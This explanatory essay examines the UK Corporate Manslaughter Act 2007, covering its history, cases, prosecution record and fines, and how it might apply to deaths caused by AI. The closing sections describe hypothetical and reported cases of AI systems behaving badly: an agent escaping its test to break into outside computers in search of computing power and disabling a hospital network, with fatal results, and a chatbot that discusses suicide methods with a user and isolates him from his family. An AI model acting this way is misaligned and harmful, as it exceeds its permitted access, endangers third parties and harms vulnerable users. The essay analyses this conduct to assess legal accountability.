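# The UK Corporate Manslaughter Act 2007 as a model for holding AI firms criminally liable

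## How the 2007 Act makes a company guilty of causing a death

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (the 2007 Act) allows United Kingdom courts to convict an organisation, rather than a person, of causing a death. It came into force on 6 April 2008. The offence in section 1 is called corporate manslaughter in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and corporate homicide in Scotland. An organisation commits it by running its activities so badly that someone to whom it owed a duty of care dies. Several current proposals to make AI developers (companies that train AI models and use them or supply them to others) criminally liable share this idea of organisational fault, though most do not copy the Act's text.

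### The old law and the Herald of Free Enterprise

Before 2008, prosecutors who wanted to convict a company over a death had to charge it with gross negligence manslaughter, the common-law crime of causing a death by a very serious breach of a duty of care. Judges had developed that crime for human defendants. They applied it to companies through the identification doctrine, under which a company is guilty only if a person who is its "directing mind and will" is personally guilty. The phrase comes from a 1915 civil case. In 1957 Lord Justice Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as the brain and ordinary employees as "nothing more than hands to do the work".

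The courts counted only people near the top of a company as its mind rather than its hands. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* as the leading case in its 1996 report *Legislating the Criminal Code*. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the manager of a supermarket branch was not part of the company's mind. Tesco could therefore blame the offence on him as "another person" and escape conviction.

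The doctrine's best-known failure followed the loss of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise on 6 March 1987. The ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, who should have shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who had a duty to ensure that they were shut, thought it enough to see that the assistant bosun was at the controls. The master followed a system that the senior master had approved, and the company's standing orders did not mention closing the doors. Company ships had sailed with open doors before, and managers had not acted on the reports. A judicial inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen traced the fault up to the board of directors and concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

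Prosecutors charged the owner, P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The Independent's *When tragedy strikes, who is to blame?* reports that the trial collapsed in October 1990 after 27 days. Mr Justice Turner told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. Turner had accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. But the case against P&O failed because the prosecution did not have enough evidence to convict anyone senior enough to embody the company. He also refused to allow what lawyers call aggregation, in which the jury adds together the faults of several people, none of them guilty alone, to find the company guilty.

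Besides satisfying the identification doctrine, the prosecution had to show, as the law then stood, that a prudent mariner would have seen the danger of sailing with open doors as obvious and serious. Masters employed by P&O testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described different precautions on their own ships but did not condemn P&O's system. The Law Commission thought such evidence would have been a problem for the prosecution even under some form of aggregation, because it suggested that P&O's habits were not unique in the industry.

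A case about a rail crash ended any hope that judges would change the rule themselves. In September 1997 a high-speed train ran through a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven passengers. Both devices designed to prevent this were off, and the driver was alone in the cab. In the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the prosecution argued that the train company had itself broken a duty to operate a safe system, whoever in the company was to blame. The judges disagreed, confirming the identification doctrine, rejecting aggregation again and leaving reform to Parliament. The company had pleaded guilty to a lesser health and safety offence, for what the trial judge called "a serious fault of senior management".

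The old law favoured large firms. In a small business, the owner is the directing mind and often gives the dangerous order in person. The first company convicted of manslaughter in England, OLL Ltd in 1994, was a one-man company, so its managing director's conviction automatically made it guilty too. Directors of a large company are rarely close to the work that kills someone, and the more power they delegate to semi-independent managers, the harder it is to find a guilty person at the top. The minister Gerry Sutcliffe told the Commons that management failures in large organisations "can rarely be laid at the door of a senior individual manager" (Hansard, 2007). The legal scholar Victoria Roper (2022) reports in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* that prosecutors indicted 30 companies under the old law and convicted 8, all of them small.

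### From "management failure" to the senior management test

The Law Commission rejected three ways of widening corporate liability before it settled on a fourth. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, would punish a company even if it had taken great care to prevent the accident. Aggregation would still require a detailed inquiry into what particular officers did and knew. Some theorists wanted courts to infer a company's fault from how it responded after the accident, but the Commission thought that was too large a change to make for one crime.

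The Law Commission proposed a new offence of "corporate killing". The prosecution would have to prove that a "management failure" caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected of the corporation. A management failure meant a failure to ensure people's health and safety in the way the corporation managed or organised its activities. Prosecutors would not need to find a guilty individual. They also would not need to prove that the risk was obvious, because a corporation cannot itself notice a risk. The offence would depend on the kind of conduct involved, whatever the rank of the person responsible.

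The Law Commission modelled the test on the employer's duty in civil law to provide a safe system of work. If a company's lorry driver kills someone by dangerous driving, that alone is not a management failure. It may be one if the driver was exhausted because the company demanded excessive hours, or had no adequate system for noticing that she worked them. The Commission applied the test to the Herald and thought a jury could probably have convicted P&O for failing to devise a safe system for operating its ferries.

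The government's draft Bill of March 2005 was narrower, targeting gross failings by senior management. The UK Government explained that a homicide charge should be kept for "the very worst cases of management failure". Two committees of MPs examined the draft and warned that it created a "perverse incentive" for top bosses to delegate safety decisions to junior staff, as Thomas (2005) reported. They also pointed out that, for the same failure in the same factory, a company might be convicted if it owned only that factory but not if it owned ten.

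In the UK Government's reply of March 2006, *Draft Corporate Manslaughter Bill*, ministers accepted that the test needed replacing. But under the Bill they introduced that July, as Mondaq's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Bill Issued* summarised it, the way "senior managers" ran the activities still had to cause the death. A Commons committee loosened this so that the management of the organisation as a whole had to cause the death, with senior management's part in it a substantial element of the breach. The law reform group JUSTICE wanted to go further, and its *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Bill* (2006) proposed removing the reference to senior management and going back to "a management failure by the organisation". Parliament kept the committee's version, which is now section 1(3).

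### The offence, part by part

The first conviction under the 2007 Act came in February 2011, against Cotswold Geotechnical (Holdings) Ltd, a firm with eight employees that surveyed the ground on building sites. In September 2008 Alexander Wright, a 27-year-old geologist, was taking soil samples in a deep, unsupported pit when its sides collapsed and killed him. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had already warned the company about unsupported pits. The company's sole director, Peter Eaton, had been on the site shortly before the collapse.

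Section 1(2) of the Act covers corporations, police forces, listed government departments, and any partnerships, trade unions and employers' associations that employ people. Under section 25, a corporation is any body corporate "wherever incorporated", so a foreign company can be a defendant. The main condition, under section 28, is that the person suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom. The Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, notes in its guidance for its own lawyers, *Corporate Manslaughter*, that there is generally no jurisdiction if the harm happens abroad, even where all the bad management took place in a British office. Cotswold raised no difficulty here because it was an ordinary limited company and the death occurred on an English site.

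The organisation must have owed the dead person a "relevant duty of care", which means a duty under the law of negligence (the civil law on carelessness) that falls within section 2. That section covers duties owed to employees and other workers, to people in custody, and as an occupier of premises. It also covers duties connected with supplying goods or services, construction or maintenance, any other commercial activity, and using or keeping "any plant, vehicle or other thing". The Act creates no new duties of care. Sections 3 to 7 remove or limit liability for some public functions, such as policy decisions, military operations and emergency responses.

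Under section 2(5), the judge decides whether a duty exists and finds any facts needed to decide it. In a manslaughter case against an individual, the jury decides whether the facts establish a duty. The organisation cannot rely on two defences used against negligence claims: that the victim accepted the risk, and that the victim and the defendant were breaking the law together. Wright was an employee, so Cotswold owed him the first duty on the list.

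A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" of it in the circumstances. Under section 8, the jury must consider whether the organisation broke any health and safety legislation relevant to the alleged breach and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. The jury may also consider official safety guidance, anything else it thinks relevant, and how far "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" within the organisation were likely to have encouraged the failure or produced tolerance of it. Jurors can therefore take account of a company's culture, which the old law gave them little means of doing. The Crown Prosecution Service suggests that previous near misses, disregard of the company's own written procedures and cost cutting may all be relevant. It also notes that judges often still direct juries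 in the old language of gross negligence manslaughter, with phrases such as "truly, exceptionally bad", so the threshold remains very high.

The evidence against Cotswold on this point was strong. Industry guidance barred anyone from entering an excavation deeper than 1.2 metres, yet the company had junior staff working in unsupported pits typically 2 to 3.5 metres deep, according to the trade news site The Construction Index. Wright's death therefore resulted from a routine practice that the company had continued after the HSE's warning.

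Under the senior management test in section 1(3), the organisation is guilty only if the way its senior management managed or organised its activities is "a substantial element in the breach". Senior management means the people who play significant roles in making decisions about, or running, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. This covers more people than the old "directing mind" test. The official explanatory notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* include people in strategic and regulatory compliance roles, and prosecutors think that a regional manager can qualify if the region is a substantial part of the business. The Act does not define "substantial". In their guidance, prosecutors take it to mean more than trivial and less than total, and add that a single lapse by senior management may not be enough.

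In the P&O and Southall cases, the courts refused to combine the failings of several people, but the Act allows this in two places. In deciding whether the breach was gross, the jury looks at failings at every level of the organisation. In deciding whether senior management's part was substantial, it can combine what several senior managers did or failed to do, because, as Roper notes, the definition of senior management refers to "persons" in the plural. Suppose one director cuts the maintenance budget, another leaves accident reports unread and a site foreman skips an inspection. None of the three need be grossly negligent, and the two directors' failings need not be gross even when combined, so long as they contributed substantially to a breach that was gross as a whole. The prosecution cannot succeed on the foreman's failings alone, because he is not part of senior management.

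Academic critics feared that the test would bring back the old unfairness between small and large firms, because the larger the company, the less likely any one manager is to run a "substantial" part of it. The Cotswold case could not settle the point, because the company's sole director took a direct part in the work and nobody needed to argue about who senior management was.

**Causation.** The breach must be a cause of the death, though not necessarily the main one. Prosecutors apply a test of "more than minimal contribution". If the company failed to act, they must also prove that without the gross breach the person would have survived, or at least would not have died at that time or in those circumstances. A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation. The Law Commission was concerned about this because the immediate cause of a fatal accident is often an employee's mistake,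 and it recommended an express rule that a management failure can still be a cause in such cases. The 2007 Act contains no such rule and leaves causation to the ordinary principles of criminal law.

A victim's carelessness does not bar a prosecution. Eaton's account of Wright's death suggested that Wright had been careless. HR Magazine's *Geologists death results in first UK corporate manslaughter conviction* reports that the jury heard a statement from Eaton, who said that nobody was meant to be in a pit without someone else at the surface, and that he was "astonished" that Wright had gone in after he left. The jury still convicted the company unanimously, according to SHP's *Jury returns unanimous verdict in first corporate manslaughter case*.

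### Penalties, and the position of individuals

A convicted organisation faces an unlimited fine, and the court can add two kinds of order. A remedial order under section 9 requires the organisation to correct the breach or the underlying deficiencies in its policies and practices. The court can make this order only if the prosecution applies for it after consulting the relevant safety regulator. A publicity order under section 10 requires the organisation to publicise its conviction, the particulars of the offence and the amount of the fine. Disobeying either order is a further offence.

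Cotswold was fined £385,000, payable over ten years. The fine was 115% of its turnover in the year of the accident, according to The Construction Index's *First conviction for corporate manslaughter* (2011), and the sentencing judge recognised that it might well put the company into liquidation. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. LCCSA's *R v Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings Ltd* (2011) summarises the court's view that putting a company out of business might be an acceptable consequence of a conviction. The company did go into liquidation, and a remedial order is of little use against a company that no longer operates.

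No individual can commit corporate manslaughter. Section 18 rules out even a charge of aiding or encouraging it. Nor can a victim's family begin a prosecution on its own: section 17 requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the Crown Prosecution Service, although in practice any Crown Prosecutor can give it. Section 20 abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies, and with it the identification doctrine's role in these cases. (For crimes in general, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* discusses in its draft form, now attributes senior managers' offences to their companies.)

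Directors and employees can still be prosecuted under other laws. A person can be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, and in a very small company, where one person is responsible for nearly all of the failing, the Crown Prosecution Service may prefer to charge that person instead of the company. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employee who fails to take reasonable care for others commits an offence (section 7). So does a director if the company commits a safety offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect (section 37). *Geologist death leads to first corporate manslaughter charge* (Charlton, 2009) reported that Eaton was charged with both manslaughter and a section 37 offence. A judge later ruled that he was too ill to stand trial, and the case went ahead against the company alone. Under the old law, the prosecution would still have had to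 prove that Eaton himself was guilty of manslaughter to convict the company.

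## What the prosecutions have achieved

Most companies convicted since Cotswold Geotechnical have, like it, been small firms where a single employee died. Few corporate manslaughter cases reach the appeal courts, so most never appear in the law reports, and Roper spent several years compiling her own list. By April 2021 prosecutors had charged 42 organisations and secured convictions against 29 (69 per cent), compared with 27 per cent under the old law.

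Guilty pleas help to explain the higher conviction rate. Twenty of the 29 convicted companies pleaded guilty. Of the 22 organisations that did not plead guilty, 9 (41 per cent) were convicted.

About 86 per cent of the 29 convicted companies had a turnover of £10 million or less. The only large one was CAV Aerospace, which had a turnover of £73 million and was convicted in 2015. Sixteen of the 29 have since gone into liquidation or disappeared from the companies register, and some had stopped trading before they were sentenced. Critics say that the old law would have caught nearly all the smaller firms. Roper accepts that it could have, but doubts that prosecutors would have tried, because they brought fewer cases before 2008 even though more people were dying at work then.

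### The count since 2021

The Crown Prosecution Service, which covers only England and Wales, gives later figures in *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*, a reply to a freedom of information request. The reply lists 40 prosecutions from 2011 to 2023, of which 29 ended in a guilty verdict or plea. The busiest year was 2015, when prosecutors won all eight cases. The table is not exact. For example, it shows no cases in 2019, although Roper lists a farming partnership that a court in Exeter acquitted that February.

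The safety campaigner Mick Holder (2024), in *Deadly oversight*, gives a later CPS count of 43 cases and 32 convictions up to June 2024. Northern Ireland, which has its own prosecutors, had another five convictions by the time of Roper's study. At least three more organisations have pleaded guilty since mid-2024, bringing the UK total to at least 40.

One of the three is UK Athletics, the sport's national governing body. In July 2017 parts of a metal discus cage fell in strong winds and killed Abdullah Hayayei, a Paralympian from the United Arab Emirates who was training in London. The base plates that should have steadied the cage had been missing or unused for about five years. According to the CPS's *UK Athletics fined £350,000 for corporate manslaughter following death of Paralympian*, the court sentenced the organisation on 2 June 2026, almost nine years after the death. A senior manager,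 Keith Davies, admitted a health and safety offence and received 175 hours of unpaid work.

The law firm Kingsley Napley covers the other two cases in its review, *Corporate Manslaughter: Enforcement Trends and Penalties* (2026). Fairytales Day Nursery pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter over the 2022 death of a 14-month-old in its care, and one of its staff went to prison for gross negligence manslaughter. Cotswold Rainwater Services, a guttering firm, admitted the offence after one of its engineers was electrocuted in 2024. The nursery and UK Athletics cases are less typical of the Act's record because neither victim was an employee.

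### Has the Act fallen short of the government's forecast?

In 2006 the government predicted 10 to 13 additional prosecutions a year, which it put at around 3 to 4 per cent of recorded work-related deaths. Critics usually multiply the annual prediction by the Act's age. Over 13 years, that gives 130 to 169 prosecutions, compared with the 42 that Roper found.

Roper makes two corrections. She starts counting in 2011, when the first case came to court, because the Act did not apply to earlier deaths and investigations take years. That reduces the expected number to between 100 and 130. Then she returns to the percentage. Over the decade an average of 145 people a year died at work, and 3 to 4 per cent of 145 is between 4.35 and 5.8. She rounds this to 4 to 6 prosecutions a year, or 40 to 60 over ten years, and 42 falls inside that range. (Without the rounding the range is 43.5 to 58, and 42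 falls just outside it.)

It is reasonable for Roper to use a later starting date and to expect fewer prosecutions when fewer people die, but she seems to apply the percentage to a narrower count of deaths than the government did. The government's estimate of 10 to 13 prosecutions, or 3 to 4 per cent of deaths, implies about 330 deaths a year (10 ÷ 0.03 = 333, and 13 ÷ 0.04 = 325). Roper's HSE series recorded only 247 in 2006/07, and it leaves out Northern Ireland, which accounts for at least eight of her 42 cases.

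A better adjustment would reduce the original forecast in line with the HSE's figure for deaths, which fell by 41 per cent, from 247 to an average of 145. That leaves 5.9 to 7.6 prosecutions a year, or 59 to 76 over the decade. On that basis prosecutors brought between 55 and 71 per cent of the expected cases, a much smaller shortfall than the critics calculated.

Prosecutions have not become more frequent since. The CPS recorded two in 2021, two in 2022 and three in 2023. Campaigners had expected far more from the start. Holder recalls a projection of around 45 cases a year, based on a review of workplace deaths that had already been through the system.

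### Fines

Under the old law, fines for corporate manslaughter ran from £4,000 to £90,000 and averaged about £35,500. The average in Roper's 29 cases was just over £300,000. Since February 2016 judges have followed a sentencing guideline that links the fine to the defendant's turnover. They begin at a starting point, which depends on the size of the organisation and the seriousness of the offence, and then move up or down within a range. Kingsley Napley describes expected fines as running from £300,000 to £7.5 million, but those figures are the lowest and highest starting points. The ranges are wider:

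| Size of organisation | Annual turnover | Range of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | up to £2 million | £180,000 to £800,000 |
| Small | £2 million to £10 million | £350,000 to £2.8 million |
| Medium | £10 million to £50 million | £1.2 million to £7.5 million |
| Large | over £50 million | £3 million to £20 million |

For a "very large" organisation, whose turnover greatly exceeds £50 million, the court can go higher still.

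Actual fines are near the bottom of this table. The average under the guideline, up to April 2021, was just under £400,000, which is ordinary for a micro company and close to the minimum for a small one. Fines are low partly because the defendants are so small, though some academics also think judges have been too lenient. No fine in Roper's study exceeded £1.2 million, so CAV Aerospace, which was sentenced before the guideline took effect, paid less than half of what is now the minimum for a company of its size.

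The highest fine to date appears to be the £2 million imposed in 2022 on Greenfeeds, a food waste recycling company, after two of its workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. The judge said the company had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. In 2024, Ward Recycling was fined £1.75 million for corporate manslaughter and another £400,000 for safety breaches. Official records are a poor guide to these cases. Holder found that the HSE's database listed the Greenfeeds fine as £0.00 and did not mention that two of the people who ran the company had gone to prison.

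Large organisations already pay more than this under ordinary safety law. Kingsley Napley's *Health and Safety / Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) lists a fine of £3.75 million for Network Rail, after a train killed two track workers in Wales, and one of £6 million for Cambridgeshire County Council, over a guided busway on which three people had died. Both pleaded guilty to offences under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which do not require proof of a gross breach. So a corporate manslaughter conviction mainly adds the name of the crime, at least for a large defendant.

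Courts have made little use of the Act's other penalties. They have sometimes issued publicity orders, for instance requiring a notice in a local newspaper or on the company's website. Roper found no remedial orders. She does not count this as a failure, because safety inspectors should have dealt with the hazard long before a case comes to trial.

### Public bodies and disasters

Prosecutors had charged 42 organisations by April 2021. Courts convicted one of the six that were large or very large, and 28 of the other 36. None of those convicted was a public body, and nobody had brought a case over a death in custody.

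Prosecutors have taken at least two National Health Service (NHS) trusts to trial and lost both times. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust was charged over the death of a patient after a caesarean section, but in 2016 the judge ruled that there was no case to answer.

The second case looked stronger. In 2015 a patient named Ms Figueiredo killed herself with a plastic bag on a psychiatric ward run by North East London NHS Foundation Trust. In five months there she had harmed herself or tried to 39 times, 18 of them with plastic bags, and her mother had warned managers in writing that a death was only a matter of time. Kingsley Napley reports that in June 2025, after a seven-month trial and 24 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter and convicted it of health and safety offences. Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot tell whether this one thought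 the breach was not gross, was unsure about senior management's part in it, or doubted that it caused her death. But the verdict shows that even extensive evidence of repeated warnings may not be enough to convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter.

Disasters built political support for the reform, but the Act has done little to punish companies for them. In 2011 water broke into the Gleision coal mine in south Wales and drowned four miners. The case against the operator, MNS Mining, failed in 2014. So did a later case against Wood Treatment, whose mill at Bosley in Cheshire exploded in 2015, killing four people. Prosecutors have won cases involving two deaths, including the one against Greenfeeds, but the companies convicted were much smaller than the ferry and rail companies Parliament had in mind.

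The Act's biggest test is still to come, over the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, which killed 72 people in June 2017. On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that they had sent their full case files to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) (The Star, *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, 2026). The files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, including the housing ministry and the local council (Designing Buildings, *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS*, 2026). Corporate manslaughter is one of several possible offences. The CPS has promised decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary on 14 June 2027.

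Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect the cases to be hard to build because there are so many potential defendants, with complex chains of responsibility between them. The Act allows a jury to combine the failings of several managers inside one organisation, but not those of several organisations. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove a separate gross breach, with a substantial contribution from senior management, against each company they charged.

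### Why large organisations escape conviction

Many academics blame the senior management test, which is harder to satisfy in a large company for the reasons critics gave before the Act passed. Those critics would have predicted the gap between one conviction in six and 28 in 36. Roper thinks the test matters less than the other options open to prosecutors. A safety offence requires only that the organisation exposed people to an unreasonable risk, and the HSE wins about 92 per cent of its prosecutions. If a company offers to plead guilty to a safety offence, the CPS can secure a conviction by accepting the plea and dropping the manslaughter charge. According to Roper, the cases against JTF Wholesale, Terex GB and FP McCann ended this way.

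Money also affects how well a defendant can defend itself. The Maidstone trust spent nearly £500,000 on its defence, more than some convicted companies earned in a year. Several small firms in financial trouble entered no plea or were convicted in their absence.

The best evidence for Roper's view is the contrast between Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have the same offence but different prosecutors. By April 2021 Northern Ireland had had at least eight cases and Scotland none, although the government had expected about two a year in Scotland and fewer than one a year in Northern Ireland. The wording of the Act cannot explain this difference. Roper suggests that Scottish prosecutors may be less willing to use an offence modelled on English manslaughter law. She also finds big differences between English regions, which she attributes to the experience of local police and inspectors.

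This explains why there are few cases better than it explains why large defendants win. Plea bargains appeal to prosecutors partly because the manslaughter charge might fail, and the senior management test is one reason it might. It is also unclear from the published cases how often the test stopped prosecutors from bringing a charge. Because most convicted firms were small and pleaded guilty, judges have had few occasions to say what the test means in a large company. Roper would have preferred an offence based on management failure alone, as the Law Commission proposed.

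### Deterrence

The government's main aim for the Act was to prevent deaths, and fewer people now die at work. In 2006/07 the HSE recorded 247 deaths in Great Britain, or 0.84 per 100,000 workers. About five years after Parliament passed the Act, it recorded 150, or 0.5 per 100,000. The rate then settled at around 0.45 before dropping to 0.34 in 2019/20, though the Covid-19 lockdowns probably account for some of that drop.

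Roper does not credit the Act with this fall. Workplace deaths had been declining since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and over the same period the British economy moved away from heavy industry towards services, where fewer people are killed. The timing also suggests that prosecutions had no strong effect, since most of the decline came before the end of 2012, by which time courts had convicted only three companies under the Act. Publicity about the new law may have frightened some managers into taking more care before any convictions, but that effect cannot be separated from the longer trend in the death figures.

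Holder makes a similar claim for the campaign to jail negligent bosses. Deaths among construction workers fell from 151 in 1990 to 51 in the most recent year he cites, and he attributes part of the fall to the threat of prison. That comparison has the same weakness, and it starts 18 years before the Act came into force.

To find out whether prosecutions save lives, researchers would need a group of similar workplaces that the Act did not affect. There is no obvious one, because the Act took effect across the UK on the same day. Scotland comes closest, because nobody had enforced the Act there by 2021. Workers are more likely to be killed at work in Scotland than in England, but the two countries have different mixes of industry, so the higher rate is weak evidence that prosecutions prevent deaths.

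## How the offence would apply to a death caused by an AI system

An invented case is the best way to show how the Act would apply to AI, because the prosecutions described so far arose from physical hazards such as pits, tankers and hospital wards.

In this hypothetical, an AI developer plans to test how well its newest agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) handles long projects online. Two security engineers warn the executives in writing that an earlier version tried to break into computers outside the test. They say the new agent should have no internet access until the company can confine it. The company's published safety framework, which sets out how it will manage dangerous abilities in its models, requires the same precaution. The chief executive and the head of research approve the test with internet access anyway, because a product launch is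 close. That night the agent, searching for more computing power, breaks into an English hospital's network and disables the network. Doctors lose access to test results, and a patient in intensive care dies.

The prosecution would not have to prove that the agent intended or understood anything, or even that an AI system can do so. According to the official explanatory notes to the 2007 Act, liability depends on gross negligence in the way the organisation runs its activities. The jury would therefore consider the company's decision to connect the agent to the internet, the steps it took to confine the agent, and what its executives did about the warnings. In legal terms, the agent resembles the unsupported pit in the Cotswold case, a danger that the company created and did not control.

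### Does the developer owe the patient a duty of care?

The patient never worked for the developer, used its products or visited its premises, which rules out the most familiar duties in section 2 of the 2007 Act. The closest fit is section 2(1)(c)(iii), which covers duties connected with "any other activity on a commercial basis". Testing a model before selling it is part of a developer's business, even if the test earns nothing. Prosecutors might also rely on section 2(1)(c)(iv), which covers the use or keeping of "any plant, vehicle or other thing". The developer's servers probably count as plant, but it is less clear that software is a "thing", since the other words in the list describe physical objects.

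As well as fitting a category, the duty must already exist in the law of negligence. Where that is not obvious, the Crown Prosecution Service refers its lawyers to *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). In that case, the House of Lords asked whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship between the parties was close enough, and whether it would be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty.

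The developer would argue that it had no connection with this patient or her hospital, and that a duty to her would amount to a duty to everyone whose life depends on a computer network. The prosecution would reply that the developer's own system caused physical harm, and that drivers owe a duty to strangers they might run over. The engineers' warning and the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests suggest that an intrusion was foreseeable. The prosecution seems to have the better argument, but the judge would have to decide whether a duty existed by applying negligence law to new facts.

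### Gross breach without an AI safety standard

No settled safety standard exists for testing AI agents. The jury would still have some legislation to apply, because the 2007 Act defines "health and safety legislation" as any statutory provision on health and safety matters. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks their business creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that there is no limit on who those people can be. If the developer ran the test in Britain, the jury would have to consider whether the developer broke that duty and how seriously. Prosecutors might struggle to show that the 1974 Act applied if the test ran in California.

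The Act defines health and safety guidance as covering only publications from an authority that enforces health and safety law, which excludes a company's own safety framework and voluntary industry codes. Jurors can still consider these documents, because section 8(4) lets them take into account anything else they think relevant.

The framework might be the prosecution's most useful document, because the company recorded in it, before anyone was hurt, which precautions it thought necessary. The jury could use that record to judge what could reasonably be expected of the company. The drawback is that a developer that publishes a vague framework gives prosecutors less evidence than one that makes specific commitments, although a jury could treat the lack of any proper plan as a failing in itself.

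The earlier test results would be evidence of a near miss, and the engineers' memo would show that people inside the company saw the danger. Prosecutors need not prove that a company faced a serious and obvious risk of death, but their guidance says a jury can take into account that individuals saw the risk or should have seen it. The guidance also describes reckless conduct by senior managers as strong evidence of a gross breach.

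Both sides would call experts. The defence might find experts from other AI companies who had run similar tests with similar precautions, as P&O benefited from evidence about practice on other ferries. This evidence would help the developer but would not settle the matter, because the legal test is what can reasonably be expected, and a whole industry can be careless. Experts can explain what good practice required and how far the company fell short, but they cannot simply tell the jury that the failing was gross.

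The developer would also object that it was being judged in hindsight. McNeill, in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*, argues that after any safety failure investigators will almost inevitably find missed red flags and measures that someone could have taken. The objection has some force here because AI developers employ people to imagine what could go wrong, so their files probably contain many warnings about things that never happened. A jury would want to know how specific this warning was, who read it and why they overruled it. The acquittal of the North East London NHS trust, whose managers had received repeated warnings, suggests that a memo alone might not secure a conviction. The case here is stronger because the executives also set aside their own written rule for commercial reasons.

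### Who is senior management in an AI company?

The chief executive is part of senior management. The head of research almost certainly is too, because choosing which models to build and test is a large part of an AI developer's work.

Suppose instead that the leader of a 20-person testing team had approved the test alone. The answer would then depend on what makes a part of the company's activities "substantial". Clyde & Co's *One way or another* (2026) points out that official sources suggest two measures. The notes to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which uses nearly the same definition, refer to the importance of the activity to the organisation as a whole. The prosecutors' example of a regional manager seems to depend on the size of the region. A team of 20 in a company of several thousand is tiny by headcount, but its work may decide whether the company can release its main product.

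The same uncertainty affects technology groups in which AI is one business among many. The head of AI testing may not run a substantial part of the defendant's activities if the defendant is the group's main company, but probably does if it is a separate subsidiary that develops the AI. The guidance for prosecutors is to study the company's organisation chart, tiers of management and job descriptions, but these may be unreliable in a research company where influential scientists manage few people.

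Even if the evidence showed that executives approved the test, the defence could describe the approval as a single bad decision, which may not be enough to meet the Act's senior management requirement. Prosecutors would look for earlier tests that executives had approved in the same way, or for evidence that no procedure let safety staff stop a test.

### Did the company's conduct cause the death?

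The agent's behaviour comes between the executives' decision and the patient's death. If an employee had chosen to attack the hospital, the developer could argue that the employee's free choice broke the chain of causation. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court would probably treat it more like a machine running out of control, though this appears to be untested. The developer could still argue that the attack was too extraordinary to count as a consequence of its decision, but its own engineers had predicted something similar. The developer's position would be stronger if an outside hacker had hijacked the agent.

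The prosecution must also prove that the breach, not just the test, caused the death. That is simple if the engineers had asked for the agent to run without internet access, because it could not then have reached the hospital. If they had asked only for closer monitoring, prosecutors would have to prove that someone watching would have noticed the attack and stopped it in time.

Medical evidence could be the hardest part of proving causation. In September 2020 a ransomware attack disrupted the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors considered a negligent homicide case but concluded that they could not show the delay had made a difference. An English jury would face a similar problem with a patient already in intensive care, although to establish causation the prosecution would need to prove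 only that the patient would not otherwise have died at that time.

The prosecution would have to identify a particular patient and prove that the breach contributed to that patient's death. If the shutdown delayed treatment for 2,000 patients and researchers later estimated five extra deaths, that estimate would not be enough. Civil courts have relaxed the rules on causation for some industrial diseases, but the Crown Prosecution Service says that those exceptions do not apply to corporate manslaughter.

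The developer could still be liable if the hospital had poor security or lacked backups, because the developer's breach need not be the main cause of the death. Prosecutors consider each organisation separately and could in principle charge the hospital trust as well.

### A suicide and a killing

In a different scenario, an adult user kills himself after months of conversations with the developer's chatbot, which discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. A duty of care is easier to establish here because section 2(1)(c)(i) covers the supply of goods or services "whether for consideration or not", which includes free chatbots. White & Black's *What is the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* advises manufacturers that they owe a duty to people who can reasonably be expected to use their products. The duty would remain even if the user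 had accepted terms and conditions that warned of the risks.

Causation is the main obstacle. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction, holding that he had not caused the death because the man, an adult of sound mind, had freely and deliberately chosen to inject himself. The 2007 Act leaves this rule of causation in place.

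The ruling concerned "a fully informed and responsible adult", so it may not cover a child, a person with a severe mental illness, or someone whom the chatbot had misled. *R v Rebelo* (2021) could help prosecutors. In that case, the Court of Appeal upheld the gross negligence manslaughter conviction of a man who sold a toxic slimming chemical online to a young woman with an eating disorder. The jury had to decide whether she made a free and informed choice to take it.

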